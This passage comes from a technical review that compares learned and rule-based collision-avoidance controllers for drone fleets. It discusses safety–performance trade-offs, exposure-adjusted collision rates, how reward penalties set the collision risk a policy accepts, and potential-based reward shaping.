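| Straight: Ego-Swarm 2 | 78% | 18% | 2.0% | 12.0% | 0.92 m/s |
| Straight: HDSM | 30% | 16% | 21.5% | 2.7% | 0.41 m/s |
| Swap: LEARN | 48% | 24% | 10.0% | 8.3% | 0.53 m/s |
| Swap: Ego-Swarm 2 | 44% | 28% | 4.2% | 7.4% | 0.86 m/s |
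| Swap: HDSM | 34% | 4% | 27.1% | 0.2% | 0.13 m/s |

The paper defines incomplete runs inconsistently, but its figures seem to count runs in which at least one drone never reached its goal. If so, every failure of the learned policy in the straight task was a collision after which the drones recovered and reached their goals. They could recover because the simulator knocks colliding drones off course but lets them keep flying.

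Chiu and colleagues report in their abstract that the policy has a 10% advantage over the planners. This matches the result against Ego-Swarm 2 in the straight task, where the policy succeeded in 44 of 50 runs and the planner in 39. With so few runs, the data are compatible with anything from a lead of about 5 percentage points for the planner to one of about 25 points for the policy. In the swap task, the policy led by only two runs. When the researchers retested it on that task under the same conditions, its success rate was 51% instead of 48%, a change almost as large as its lead over the planner. The policy's advantage over HDSM in the straight task, 44 successful runs to 15, is far too large to be due to chance.

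One of the figures for Ego-Swarm 2 must also be wrong, because the paper reports that 95% of its drones in the straight task arrived without a collision but that 12% hit an obstacle.

Ego-Swarm 2 flew faster than the learned policy. In the straight task, its flight time was about 15 seconds, compared with 25 for the learned policy, based on average distance divided by average speed. Chiu and colleagues trained their policy to follow paths at about half a metre per second, within the limits of their hardware, and kept to that speed in the test. The collision rates were therefore not measured at equal speed, and slower flight leaves more time to react. In the swap task, Ego-Swarm 2 was faster and had fewer collisions of both kinds. The learned policy flew more smoothly, but had only two more successful runs and two fewer incomplete ones.

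It helps to count the types of failure separately, because a single collision rate can hide large differences between them. In the swap task, HDSM had the lowest rate of obstacle collisions of any controller, at 0.2% of drones, but the highest rate of collisions between drones, at 27.1%. Chiu and colleagues attribute the collisions between drones to the way HDSM synchronises its planning, which works poorly in tight corridors.

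The policy's clearest advantage is how little equipment it needs. It runs on a single-core processor with 192 kilobytes of memory and takes as input short-range distance readings and the positions and velocities of two neighbours. The planners use depth cameras or laser scanners, build maps, and share planned paths between drones. A 47-gram drone can't carry the equipment for that, so matching Ego-Swarm 2 in the straight task is a considerable achievement, even though the policy wasn't shown to outperform it.

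### Relaying radio signals

The performance of drones that relay signals depends on where they hover and how strongly they transmit, and good positions for the radio link may be close together. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Collaborative UAV Relay Networks under Jamming Atatcks*, simulated five drones relaying data between five pairs of moving ground vehicles while two transmitters jammed the signal. The scenario is military, but a relay network after a disaster would face similar interference and spacing problems.

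At each step, a drone chooses one of seven moves and one of three transmission powers. The main baselines are hand-written rules. Under one, each drone flies towards the midpoint of its nearest pair of vehicles while nearby drones repel it. Another replaces the repulsion with a function that encourages an ideal spacing. Drones following either rule normally transmit at full power, but Nguyen and colleagues also tested versions with a fixed low power.

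The abstract reports that the learned controller achieved about 50% more throughput (data relayed per second) than the rule-based baselines, with a near-zero collision rate. The results section gives "above 150% and nearly 200%", which agrees with the abstract only if these figures mean 1.5 to 2 times the baselines' throughput. During training, the drones first moved away from the jammers and later moved closer, because the better links to the vehicles outweighed the extra interference.

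The near-zero collision rate is weak evidence that learning improves safety, because the learned controller and all the baselines used the same safety mask, which blocks moves that would soon cause a collision. The learned controller still had a lower collision penalty than the rule-based controllers, but the study doesn't show how safe it would be without the mask. All the results also come from one training run with one random seed, so a second run might have turned out differently.

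### The results side by side

| Comparison | Trials | Safety | Task performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vlaskin and colleagues: SAC and MVP, landing | 10,000 runs | Both averaged zero losses of separation; SAC had slightly more outliers | SAC 25% faster |
| The same study: PPO and MVP | 4 million training steps | PPO worse | PPO worse; drones held instead of landing |
| Ribeiro and colleagues: SAC and MVP, low density | 3 sets of routes | SAC better | About equal |
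| The same study, middle density | 3 sets of routes | About equal | About equal |
| The same study, high density | 3 sets of routes | SAC worse | About equal |
| Chiu and colleagues: PPO and Ego-Swarm 2, straight | 50 runs each | PPO had fewer obstacle collisions, but the planner's figure is doubtful | More PPO runs succeeded, within the range of chance; planner much faster |
| The same study, swap | 50 runs each | PPO had more collisions | Success about equal; planner much faster |
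| The same study: PPO and HDSM, straight | 50 runs each | PPO far fewer drone-drone collisions | PPO more successful and faster |
| Nguyen and colleagues: learned relays and rules | 1 training run | Near-zero collision penalty, with a shared safety mask | Learned relays at least 50% more throughput |

The Ribeiro rows refer to the version that controls only heading and speed. Because the baselines, tasks and measures differ, the conditions under which each type of controller did better are more informative than the number of rows in its favour.

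### What decides the result?

Crowding can hurt either kind of controller. In Ourari and colleagues' delivery test, ten drones using ORCA blocked one another and delivered nothing, while the learned policy kept delivering. But Ribeiro and colleagues' learned policy performed worse relative to MVP once traffic was denser than in training. A geometric rule fails when traffic leaves it no good velocity to choose, and a learned policy can fail before that point because the traffic no longer resembles its training.

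Crowding also limits how many flights planners can approve before take-off. *Deep reinforcement learning-based multi-agent negotiation framework for conflict-free U-Space scenarios*, by Liu, Ramos Gonzalez and colleagues, reports that current methods, which handle flight plans in order of arrival or in batches, reject nearly half of them in large scenarios. The paper proposes that learned controllers negotiate changes to the plans instead. A fair test of such a system would have to count rejected flights as lost performance, because otherwise a system could look safer by rejecting more flights.

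Differences in information can affect results as much as the method of control. The landing controller observed all ten drones at once, while each drone using MVP worked out its own manoeuvre. That study therefore compares central control with individual control as well as learning with geometry, and part of the 25% saving may come from the central view. Ribeiro and colleagues' learned policy had less information than MVP. It observed four neighbours, while MVP took account of every conflict it predicted over the next 300 seconds.

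Learned controllers may handle position errors better than non-learning ones. Vlaskin, Rahman and colleagues (2025) added random errors to the drones' observed positions in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Drone Conflict Resolution Under Uncertainty*. The learned policy consistently had fewer losses of separation than MVP, and training it with the errors made little difference. The policy mostly changed speed and stayed on course, whereas position errors directly affect MVP's manoeuvres.

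Command rate matters because drones keep moving while a computer calculates. Papuc, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Strategizing at Speed*, studied this in races between two drones. One planner used model predictive control and predicted the opponent's path without considering how the opponent might react. The other solved a game at every step to account for how each drone responds to the other. The game-solving planner won at moderate speeds but lost its advantage at higher speeds because its answers came too late. At 10 metres per second, a drone would travel half a metre during a 50-millisecond calculation, which is more than the 35 centimetres that the race rules required the drone behind to keep from the one in front.

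Papuc and colleagues then trained a neural network to approximate the solution of the game, and it beat both planners in simulation and on real drones. They trained it by directly reducing the cost function that the game-solving planner minimises, rather than by reinforcement learning, and a small optimisation at the end keeps the commands within the drone's limits. Even so, the result shows one advantage that learned controllers can have over planners, because most of the computing takes place before the flight. In the landing study, however, the learned controller was the slower one.

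Tuning effort is harder to compare because papers rarely report how long each type of controller took to set up. Chiu and colleagues tested nine versions of their policy in the straight task, with different training methods, rewards and networks. Success rates ranged from 2% to 88%, a far wider spread than the 10-point gap between the best version and Ego-Swarm 2. If researchers pick the best of several policies by its final test score, that score is likely to be too high, and a planner tested with only one set of parameters doesn't get the same advantage. SAC and PPO also produced very different landing controllers from the same reward, so PPO's failure there is weak evidence about reinforcement learning in general.

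Non-learning baselines can also benefit from tuning. Ribeiro and colleagues set MVP's look-ahead time to 300 seconds because that gave MVP its best results in their simulation, although drone studies often use less than a minute. This made the comparison a harder test for the learned policy. They warn that such a long look-ahead would probably work less well if positions and future paths were uncertain.

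A learned controller can also do better because the baseline was designed for a different task. MVP was designed for free flight and does not decide the order in which ten drones should land. A planner that assigned each drone an arrival time might recover some of the 25% that the learned controller saved. In the relay study, the rules do not account for jamming and never change the drones' transmission power. The learned drones could respond to jamming and adjust their power, and they trained for 1.2 million steps against jammers that never moved. A stronger baseline would choose positions and powers by optimising the predicted data rate.

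Some studies have no non-learning baseline. In *Modeling Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance Strategy of Drone Swarms*, Fang, Chen and colleagues report collision rates of 2.1% to 4.2% among fixed obstacles, well below those of seven other methods, but all seven are learned. In *SafeSwarm*, Tadevosyan, Osipenko and colleagues (2025) compare their landing controller only with an earlier learned one. On fixed platforms, the new controller landed successfully in 95% of cases, compared with about 92% for the earlier one, but took 17 seconds instead of 12. These results help in choosing between learned controllers, but they don't show whether a potential field or a planner would have had fewer collisions or landed the drones sooner in the same simulation.

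## Why can the safest controller be the weakest at the task?

The controller with the fewest collisions in a comparison sometimes also gets the least done. It may fly its drones less, so they meet fewer others. It may stop them in uncertain situations, or leave room for manoeuvres that neighbouring drones never make. Its rules may not cover part of the job, such as holding a formation. A fleet operator needs to know which of these is happening, because a controller that is safe only because it flies less would have more collisions if it had to deliver as many parcels as the others.

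### Flying less

A fleet's number of collisions equals its number of encounters, known as its exposure, multiplied by the share of encounters that end in a collision. A better avoidance method lowers that share, while flying slowly or waiting on the ground requires no skill and lowers exposure.

Suppose drones cross an area in random directions, with $\rho$ drones per square kilometre and an average relative speed of $u$. Relative to the rest of the traffic, each drone sweeps out a strip $2R$ wide and $u$ long every hour, so it comes within a distance $R$ of another drone about

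$$2R\rho u$$

times an hour. With one drone per square kilometre, a distance of 50 metres and a flying speed of 10 metres per second, that makes 4.6 encounters an hour. If every drone flies at half the speed, the figure falls to 2.3. But a five-kilometre flight then takes twice as long, so it has 0.64 encounters at either speed. The slow fleet looks twice as safe per hour and no safer per flight.

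If the slow fleet must match the fast fleet's daily deliveries, it also needs twice as many drones in the air at once, and each flight then has about 1.3 encounters. Slow drones have longer to react, so they may still collide less often, but only if they avoid collisions in more of those encounters.

In Sharifi and colleagues' delivery simulation, the random drones averaged 0.10 near mid-air collisions per run at the last intersection, compared with 0.22 for the learned policies and 0.77 for the rule-based controllers. But only about four of the twenty random drones got that far, so they had fewer chances to come close to each other. Dividing by the number of pairs of drones corrects for this: four drones form 6 pairs and twenty form 190, so the rate per pair was roughly 1.7% for the random drones, 0.4% for the rule-based ones and 0.1% for the learned ones. The 1.7% is approximate because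 the number of survivors varied from run to run, but the gap is wide enough to conclude that the random drones had the highest rate.

The learned policies, however, had fewer near-collisions than the rules even though their drones took 23% to 25% longer to fly the same routes and so spent more time in shared airspace. Exposure therefore doesn't explain their better safety record. In that comparison, the safer controller gave up speed for safety.

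### A ranking that reverses

Suppose a delivery company tests two controllers on the same fleet and gets these results:

| | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions per 100 hours | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Deliveries per hour | 60 | 100 |
| Collisions per 10,000 deliveries | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Hours needed for 30,000 deliveries | 500 | 300 |
| Expected collisions in those hours | 3.0 | 2.7 |

B collides 1.5 times as often per hour as A but makes 1.67 times as many deliveries, so it has fewer collisions per delivery. A would be safer per delivery only if B had more than 1.0 collisions per 100 hours.

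The right denominator depends on what stays fixed. If the company has 30,000 parcels to deliver, B will cause fewer collisions. If it flies from morning to evening regardless, and B's speed brings in more orders, B will cause 50% more collisions each year. The severity of collisions may matter too. If B delivers more because its drones fly 1.67 times as fast, each drone carries 2.8 times the kinetic energy into a collision, which could easily outweigh B's 10% lower collision rate per delivery.

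Confirming either ranking would also take a very long trial. The company would have to fly about 13,000 hours with each controller to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference per hour at the usual 5% significance level. It would need about 15 million deliveries with each to detect the smaller difference per delivery.

### Waiting instead of arriving

In *A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control*, Tayal, Singh and colleagues (2025) simulated five vehicles that had two seconds to reach their goals without coming too close to one another. The penalty for each run was the vehicles' average distance from their goals, added up over time, so every moment a vehicle waited added to the penalty.

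One of the methods compared, MPPI, is a form of model predictive control. At each step it simulates 8,000 random sequences of commands and averages them, giving the most weight to those with the lowest predicted cost. Another method added a safety filter based on a control barrier function (CBF), a function of the vehicles' state that is non-negative when they are safe. The filter changes any command that would break the safety condition. A third, C-SAC, was a version of SAC that discouraged collisions without forbidding them.

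MPPI with the filter had no collisions in any run, but it had the highest cost of any method, 192% above that of the paper's own method. Without the filter, MPPI was safe in 90% of runs, and its cost was 148% above that of the paper's method. With both versions, the vehicles ended far from their goals. Tayal and colleagues report that MPPI got into several deadlocks, which they attribute to choosing the best of a limited sample of plans. C-SAC's vehicles moved less cautiously and collided, but their cost was still 164% above that of the paper's method, so the extra risk did not bring it below that of unfiltered MPPI.

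The same paper has a simpler test, in which one boat crosses a current between two boulders. There, the three comparison methods show a clear trade-off:

| Method | Safe runs | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| C-SAC | 76% | 7.5% |
| MPPI | 89% | 33% |
| MPPI with filter | 100% | 51% |

These costs probably make the filter look a little worse than it is. Tayal and colleagues calculated cost only from safe runs, so if the other methods failed mostly from difficult starting points, those points raised only the filter's average.

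Still, the paper's own method was also safe in every run of both tests, and with five vehicles its cost was about a third of the filtered planner's. It trains a neural network to estimate the lowest cost the vehicles can achieve without colliding, which lets them adjust their paths early. The filter corrects one command at a time, regardless of where the detour leads. The filtered planner's high cost therefore came from the way it kept the vehicles safe and was not necessary for safety.

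Vehicles wait more often as space gets tighter. In *Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control*, a learned controller steered up to 128 simulated cars among 32 obstacles. At least 99.12% of the cars avoided every collision at each fleet size, but with 128 cars only 84% also reached their goals, so at least 15% stayed safe without arriving. The same controller performed almost as well with large drone fleets as with small ones, probably because drones can also avoid one another by climbing or descending.

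A controller that stops drones from completing an order may be doing the right thing. *SkySim* (2026), a simulator for controlling drone swarms with natural-language instructions, ordered ten drones to fly to a single point. A potential field pushed them apart once they came slightly closer than 0.8 metres, so they never carried out the order. When each drone was told to swap places with the one opposite, the same potential field guided them round one another to their targets. If only completed orders counted, the first test would be scored as a failure.

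Learned policies can also acquire the habit of waiting if the collision penalty is large compared with the reward for arriving.

### Leaving room for the worst case

A controller can't use a manoeuvre that its safety rule forbids. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of all possible flight plans, $\mathcal{S}$ the smaller set that the rule allows, and $J$ the task score, then

$$\max_{a\,\in\,\mathcal{S}} J(a) \;\le\; \max_{a\,\in\,\mathcal{A}} J(a).$$

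A rule cannot raise the best possible score, and it lowers that score only if it forbids every plan that achieves it. A good rule mostly forbids plans that nobody would want to use.

*Anti-Jamming based on Null-Steering Antennas and Intelligent UAV Swarm Behavior* (2025) tightened the collision rule in stages for a swarm that had to maintain radio links despite jamming. With collisions allowed, the learned controller matched or beat a genetic algorithm, which improves a set of solutions by repeatedly varying and selecting them. When the drones' final positions had to be free of collisions, the controller met that requirement and kept the links stable. When the rule covered the whole flight, performance fell. Training on varied starting positions also became unstable, so some of the loss may have come from the difficulty of learning under the rule rather than from the manoeuvres it ruled out.

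Other kinds of guarantees have a similar effect. In *Dynamic one-time delivery of critical data by small and sparse UAV swarms* (2025), a non-learning baseline guarantees that a message arrives on time. Drones trained with MAPPO moved less conservatively and generally delivered the message sooner in fleets of up to seven. But their overall score was slightly below the baseline's with seven drones and further below it with nine. Because the simulation contains no randomness, an operator could check in advance whether the learned policy would fail and use the baseline if so.

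*Decentralized Consensus Inference-based Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Constrained UAV Pursuit-Evasion Game* (Xiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes an experiment that isolates the effect of assuming the worst case. In the paper's full task, a drone fleet visits target areas while escaping a pursuer; the civilian example is dropping supplies near a wildfire. The experiment is a separate test without the pursuer, in which six to eight drones fly to a destination in formation among obstacles.

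Xiang and colleagues trained one policy without obstacles and another with obstacles from the start. They combined the first policy's formation skills with the second's obstacle avoidance and trained the result further. They then made a cautious version of the combined policy by changing its sensor readings. Whenever a laser beam detected an obstacle, however far away, the policy received a reading of 0.2 metres, the minimum safe distance. It therefore reacted to every detected obstacle as if about to hit it.

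The table shows averages over 50 test runs, with results for six drones before the slash and eight after it. Xiang and colleagues report an average collision probability but do not say whether it is per drone, per run or per time step.

| Controller | Time in formation (s) | Time at destination (s) | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained without obstacles | 59.6 / 45.8 | 46.2 / 53.9 | 11.4% / 13.2% |
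| Trained with obstacles from the start | 17.7 / 0.1 | 35.5 / 1.7 | 0.86% / 2.56% |
| Combined | 49.7 / 41.5 | 36.7 / 36.9 | 0.78% / 1.14% |
| Combined, cautious version | 29.5 / 20.3 | 24.2 / 26.6 | 0.36% / 0.62% |
| ORCA-based | 24.5 / 7.7 | 45.1 / 28.5 | 0.40% / 0.66% |

With eight drones, the cautious version had 46% fewer collisions than the combined policy, but it spent 51% less time in formation and 28% less time at the destination. With six drones, it was the safest controller in the table and spent the least time at the destination. Because only the sensor readings changed, it must have performed worse because it reacted to obstacles that were not yet a threat.

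A CBF makes this kind of caution adjustable. If $h$ is the barrier function, the controller may use only commands that satisfy

$$\dot{h} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes. Suppose $h$ is simply the gap between two drones beyond their minimum distance, and the gap is 10 metres. With $\alpha = 1$ per second, they may approach each other at up to 10 metres per second. With $\alpha = 0.01$, they may approach at only 0.1 metres per second, and closing the gap to 1 metre takes almost four minutes instead of 2.3 seconds.

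*Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* tested values from 0.01 to 100 on simulated cars, with higher values giving the cars more freedom to approach. A value of 1 worked best. At 0.01, the cars were so conservative that fewer reached their goals. Performance also fell at higher values, probably because the cars then made large corrections that could break the safety condition between two time steps.

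### Avoiding collisions but ignoring the task

The ORCA-based controller in Xiang and colleagues' test was almost as safe as the cautious policy, but it was weak at formation. It held formation for about half as long as the combined policy with six drones and less than a fifth as long with eight. Xiang and colleagues also describe it as poor at navigation, but it spent more time at the destination than the combined policy with both six and seven drones.

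This is expected because ORCA's calculation doesn't measure the shape of the formation. It treats a swerve that breaks up the formation the same as an equally large swerve that preserves it. ORCA can therefore get the drones to the right place and still do badly at a task that also depends on their formation.

A controller can neglect the task and still be unsafe. With eight drones, the policy trained among obstacles from the start almost never had them in formation or at their destination, and they collided about four times as often as under the cautious policy.

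### When doing nothing is dangerous

Where paths converge, drones have to act to stay apart. In the landing simulation by Vlaskin and colleagues, drones that ignored one another lost separation. Of the methods Sharifi and colleagues compared, choosing actions at random had the lowest mission success and the most near mid-air collisions.

A hovering drone also remains exposed to traffic. In the random-traffic model above, a drone that stops while all the others keep flying has 3.6 encounters an hour, compared with 4.6 if it keeps moving, a drop of only about a fifth. Its safety then depends on the others avoiding it. Hovering works well when the whole fleet stops or when the drone has its own place to wait.

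None of the multi-drone studies discussed so far has a random or hovering baseline that is both the safest and the weakest at the task. The closest match is Tayal and colleagues' filtered planner, which had the highest cost and a perfect safety record, but the lowest-cost method had a perfect safety record too. In Nguyen and colleagues' relay study, the learned drones outperformed the safety-oriented rules on both throughput and collision penalty.

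A trade-off can also appear because the simulation penalizes collisions too lightly. *Visual Swarm Navigation via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Evolutionary Hybrid Design* (2026) tested a bold exploration policy under two rules. When robots lost points for a collision but could carry on, they explored an average of 20.38 sectors. When a collision stopped a robot permanently, the average fell to 11.48, below the 13.61 of a more cautious policy under the same rule. Real drones often can't keep flying after a collision, so a test that lets them continue will overstate what a collision-prone controller can achieve.

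### The case for and against a combined score

Collision-free completion counts a drone as a failure if it crashes or never arrives. In one test with cars in the 2023 graph barrier function study, MDCBF, an earlier method that learns a barrier function for each pair of vehicles, was at least as safe as the study's new method but brought fewer cars to their goals. MAPPO brought nearly all the cars to their goals but had many collisions, as it did in the tests with obstacles. The new method had the highest share of cars that reached their goals safely, but a ranking by safety alone could have put MDCBF first.

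The study also objects to measuring safety by the share of collision-free states, a measure some earlier work used. Its tests with cars lasted 2,500 time steps. If every car collided once, for one step, 99.96% of the states would be collision-free, even though no car would have completed the test safely.

The combined score correctly identified MAPPO's policy as unsafe in that test with cars, but the result is weaker evidence about reinforcement learning in general, because the policy was doing roughly what its reward encouraged. A car earned 10 points for reaching the goal and lost 0.1 points for each time step in collision, so it could spend 99 steps in collision and still gain from arriving.

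A combined score has several blind spots:

- **Speed.** A flight that takes two minutes counts the same as one that takes nine if the time limit is ten. With a three-minute limit, the slower flight would count as a failure. The choice of limit can therefore decide whether a cautious controller wins.
- **Location.** In *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026), policies trained to keep clear of obstacles ended with no collisions, but they reached only 84% of goals at the far edge of their region, compared with 98% elsewhere. For a delivery company, a respectable average could hide a few streets that often get no parcels.
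- **Responsibility.** In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three learned drones completed 91.67% of the course when they raced a human pilot, who completed 58.33%. The pilot had completed every race alone without a collision. The completion rates don't show who flew into whom.

A weighted score can include speed and distance, but the weights may not match what its designers want. Xiang and colleagues used a reward that combined formation, navigation and collisions. With eight drones, the cautious policy scored clearly better than the combined one, at -73 against -107 per time step. They still chose the combined policy for their later experiments because the cautious one lost too much formation and navigation performance, and they kept the cautious one as a backup for dense obstacles.

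Grouping runs by whether they had a collision and whether they finished, then reporting the share in each of the four groups, avoids much of this problem. With Wu and Scaglione's reference planner, 35% of runs finished without a collision, 48% finished despite a collision, 7% had no collision but did not finish, and 10% had a collision and did not finish. More caution could help only the 58% of runs that had a collision, while the 7% would need a planner that waits less readily.

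## How do the reward and the training partners set the risk a policy takes?

A reward that subtracts points for collisions and for lost time determines how much collision risk is worth taking to save time. Designers rarely calculate this trade-off, although it follows from a few numbers in the reward. Training partners also affect how often trained drones collide, because a policy learns how risky a manoeuvre is from the drones it encounters in training.

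### The price of a shortcut

Suppose a drone can either fly round a neighbour or take a shortcut close past it. The reward subtracts a small step cost at every time step, and the shortcut saves $D$ points of these costs. It also adds $p$ to the probability of a collision. A collision costs a penalty of $C$ points and, if it ends the flight, the future reward $G$ that the drone would still have earned. On average, the shortcut changes the drone's total by

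$$D - p\,(C+G),$$

so a policy that maximises reward takes it whenever

$$p < \frac{D}{C+G}.$$

If a policy loses 0.01 points per step and the shortcut saves 20 steps, $D$ is 0.2. The table shows how much the shortcut can increase the collision probability before it lowers the expected total reward.

| Collision penalty $C$ | Future reward lost $G$ | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% |
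| 10 | 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 1.8% |
| 10 | 10 | 1% |

Ending the flight after a crash can therefore reduce the risk a policy takes as much as a tenfold increase in the penalty would. The limit applies to each decision, so a drone that takes five shortcuts, each with a 2% chance of a collision, has almost a 10% chance of colliding during the flight.

In a mid-air collision, the other drone also loses its own $C+G$. If each drone's reward counts only its own losses, the policy takes up to twice the risk that would be best for the fleet. A reward shared by the whole fleet removes this excess risk, but makes it harder for the training algorithm to work out which drone's action caused the penalty.

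Some published rewards justify a surprisingly high risk of collision. Under Batra and colleagues' reward, a policy gained 1 point by saving one second of hovering a metre from the goal and lost 5 points for a collision. Saving that second therefore justified a collision risk of up to 20%, ignoring the proximity penalty and the effect of being knocked off course.

In other cases, no collision penalty is needed. In *SkyDreamer*, Verraest, Bahnam and colleagues (2025) trained a single racing drone to fly from camera images at up to 21 metres per second. A crash ended the training flight, so the drone lost all further rewards for progress and for passing gates. The team left out a separate penalty for hitting gates because it hindered learning and the lost rewards made it redundant.

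This works only if continuing to fly would earn points. If most of the remaining rewards are negative, $G$ is negative too, and an early crash stops the losses. That may explain a failure in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, although the study does not test the cause. It trained a simulated robot arm to reach past obstacles. In preliminary experiments where a collision ended the run, the policy without an added safety term reached a 100% collision rate. The arm lost points at every step for elapsed time and for its distance from the goal, so an arm that never arrived would lose more than 5 points over a full run, while the standard collision penalty was only 0.2.

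### Working back from an acceptable risk

In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) used this kind of calculation to test published rewards. They considered three outcomes for a self-driving car: staying parked, arriving safely and crashing halfway. They calculated the crash probability at which driving and staying parked score the same on average. If people would not accept that probability on a real road, the reward sets the wrong trade-off between arriving and crashing, however well the policy maximises it.

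Nine rewards from the research literature were described in enough detail to test. Under seven of them, a car scored more by crashing halfway than by staying parked. The other two gave the parked car the higher score, but still favored driving at crash rates that were far too high. Knox and colleagues roughly estimate that, even under the stricter of these two, driving scored better than staying parked for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk 16- and 17-year-olds do. One of the nine rewards was for a racing video game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

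The same test works for a delivery drone. Suppose a delivery earns 10 points, a crash loses 50 and staying on the ground scores zero. Flying scores better if

$$10\,(1-p) > 50\,p,$$

so the drone should keep flying as long as fewer than one flight in six ends in a crash. An operator who would accept only one crash in 10,000 flights needs a penalty of 99,990 points.

### Drones that learn to stay on the ground

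A penalty of 99,990 points may express the operator's preferences correctly, but an untrained policy can hardly learn from it. If the policy crashes in half its flights, it loses almost 50,000 points per flight on average, while staying on the ground loses nothing. Training therefore makes the policy fly less and less, until it hardly ever takes off and no longer collects the experience it needs to learn to fly safely. Knox and colleagues describe this as a conservative local optimum, meaning that every small change to the policy lowers its score even though a much better policy exists.

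Even the penalty of 50 has this effect at first. With a 50% crash rate, the average flight loses 20 points, and it gains points only once the crash rate falls below one in six.

Large penalties can also disrupt training while the drone is still flying. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) taught a small Crazyflie drone to avoid collisions and found that raising the safety penalties made ordinary PPO training unstable. One possible reason is that a rare collision penalty much larger than every other reward makes the training signal very noisy, because one batch of flights may include a collision and the next may not.

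Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small collision penalty and raising it as the policy improves, until it reflects the risk people would accept. If the increase stops too early, the final policy takes more risk than that. Engineers can also start from a policy that already flies well, and some algorithms adjust the penalty weight automatically during training.

### Why a penalty for contact leaves little margin

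A penalty for contact alone is zero whether a drone passes ten metres or one millimetre from an obstacle. If the reward also subtracts points for every step, the best path is the shortest one that avoids contact, which runs along the obstacle's surface. If positions vary during training, some safety margin increases the expected reward because it lowers the probability of contact. Once the margin exceeds the largest variation in training, that probability is zero, and extra distance only lengthens the flight.

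*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (November 2026) measured this effect with its simulated robot arm, not with drones. The arm had to move its tip to a goal past two pillars, which drifted by up to 15 millimetres. The policy observed the tip and the goal but not the pillars, though it could learn roughly where they stood because their average positions never changed. The pillars had a radius of 3 centimetres in training, and the tests widened them to as much as 5.5 centimetres.

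The basic reward subtracted 0.2 points for every step in which the tip was inside a pillar. The augmented reward also subtracted

$$1.5\left(\frac{8 - d}{8}\right)^2$$

points per step for each pillar less than 8 centimetres away, where $d$ is the clearance in centimetres. This is a potential field like Khatib's, but it acts through the reward during training instead of steering the arm directly.

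The table shows the average results. A run was a safe success if the tip reached the goal without touching a pillar.

| Reward | Policies trained | Smallest clearance | Safe success, 3 cm pillars | Safe success, 5.5 cm pillars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact penalty of 0.2 | 30 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 9.5% |
| Contact penalty of 5 | 10 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 8.8% |
| Contact penalty of 10 | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 18.0% |
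| Contact penalty of 0.2 plus potential field | 30 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 89.4% |

When the pillars were the same size as in training, the potential field made no clear difference to safe success. It helped when the pillars were larger, because drones in the potential-field arm had left enough room for them. The wider detour made the path about 19% longer.

The larger penalties did not reliably produce the same margin. A penalty of 10 lowered the collision rate with 3-centimetre pillars from 6.5% to 1.0%, as expected from the exchange rate. But the average clearance was 17.3 millimetres, only slightly more than the pillars' 15-millimetre drift. With the widest pillars, only two of the ten policies trained with this penalty had a safe success rate of at least 50%, compared with all 30 policies trained with the potential field.

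Better sensing did not solve the problem either. When the policy could observe each pillar's position and its own clearance from the pillar, the version without the potential field collided in 83.1% of runs with the widest pillars. With the field, the rate was at most 1.2%. The study suggests that, even then, the basic reward penalized collisions too lightly to make a detour worthwhile.

The potential field had drawbacks besides the longer path. Doubling its weight stopped three of ten policies from learning to reach the goal. The policies also learned to keep a fixed distance while training with narrow pillars, so their margin shrank as the pillars grew. A conventional potential-field planner that knew the pillars' positions and widths kept about 49 millimetres clear at every width and never collided, but its paths were more than twice as long. Varying the pillars' width during training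 might have produced a margin without an extra reward term, but the study did not try this.

Designers of drone rewards also use penalties that begin before contact. Ourari and colleagues counted a collision when two drones came within 1.5 metres of each other, but tuned their penalty to begin at 7 metres. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *E2E-Fly*, list several forms for quadrotors, including one with a term that grows with both closeness and approach speed. Within a metre of contact, this term subtracts

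$$v\,(1-d)^2$$

points, where $v$ is the speed of approach and $d$ the remaining gap in metres. At half a metre, a drone closing at 4 metres per second loses 1 point per step, and one closing at 1 metre per second loses a quarter of a point. Drones flying side by side in formation lose nothing through this term, because they are not approaching each other. Sun and colleagues note that designers still tune such rewards largely by rules of thumb.

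### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

Adding rewards to guide learning is known as reward shaping. Some forms speed up training without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved this for rewards of the form

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after an action, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\Phi$ is any function of the state, called a potential. Over a flight of $T$ steps, the intermediate terms cancel:

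$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero at the end, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends on where the drone started, not on what it did, so it shifts every policy's score by the same amount.

For example, suppose $\Phi$ falls from 0 to −3 as a drone approaches a neighbour and rises back to 0 as it leaves. Without discounting, the drone loses 3 points on the way in and regains them on the way out, so a close pass carries no net penalty. An ordinary proximity penalty subtracts points at every step near the neighbour and never returns them. It therefore moves the best path further from the neighbour, as the potential field in the robot-arm study did.

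Potential-based shaping still helps early in training, because a drone loses points as it nears an obstacle or another drone, before it collides. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, shaping has the same effect as better initial estimates of future reward. A learner that starts with $\Phi$ added to those estimates makes the same updates as one that receives the shaping rewards.

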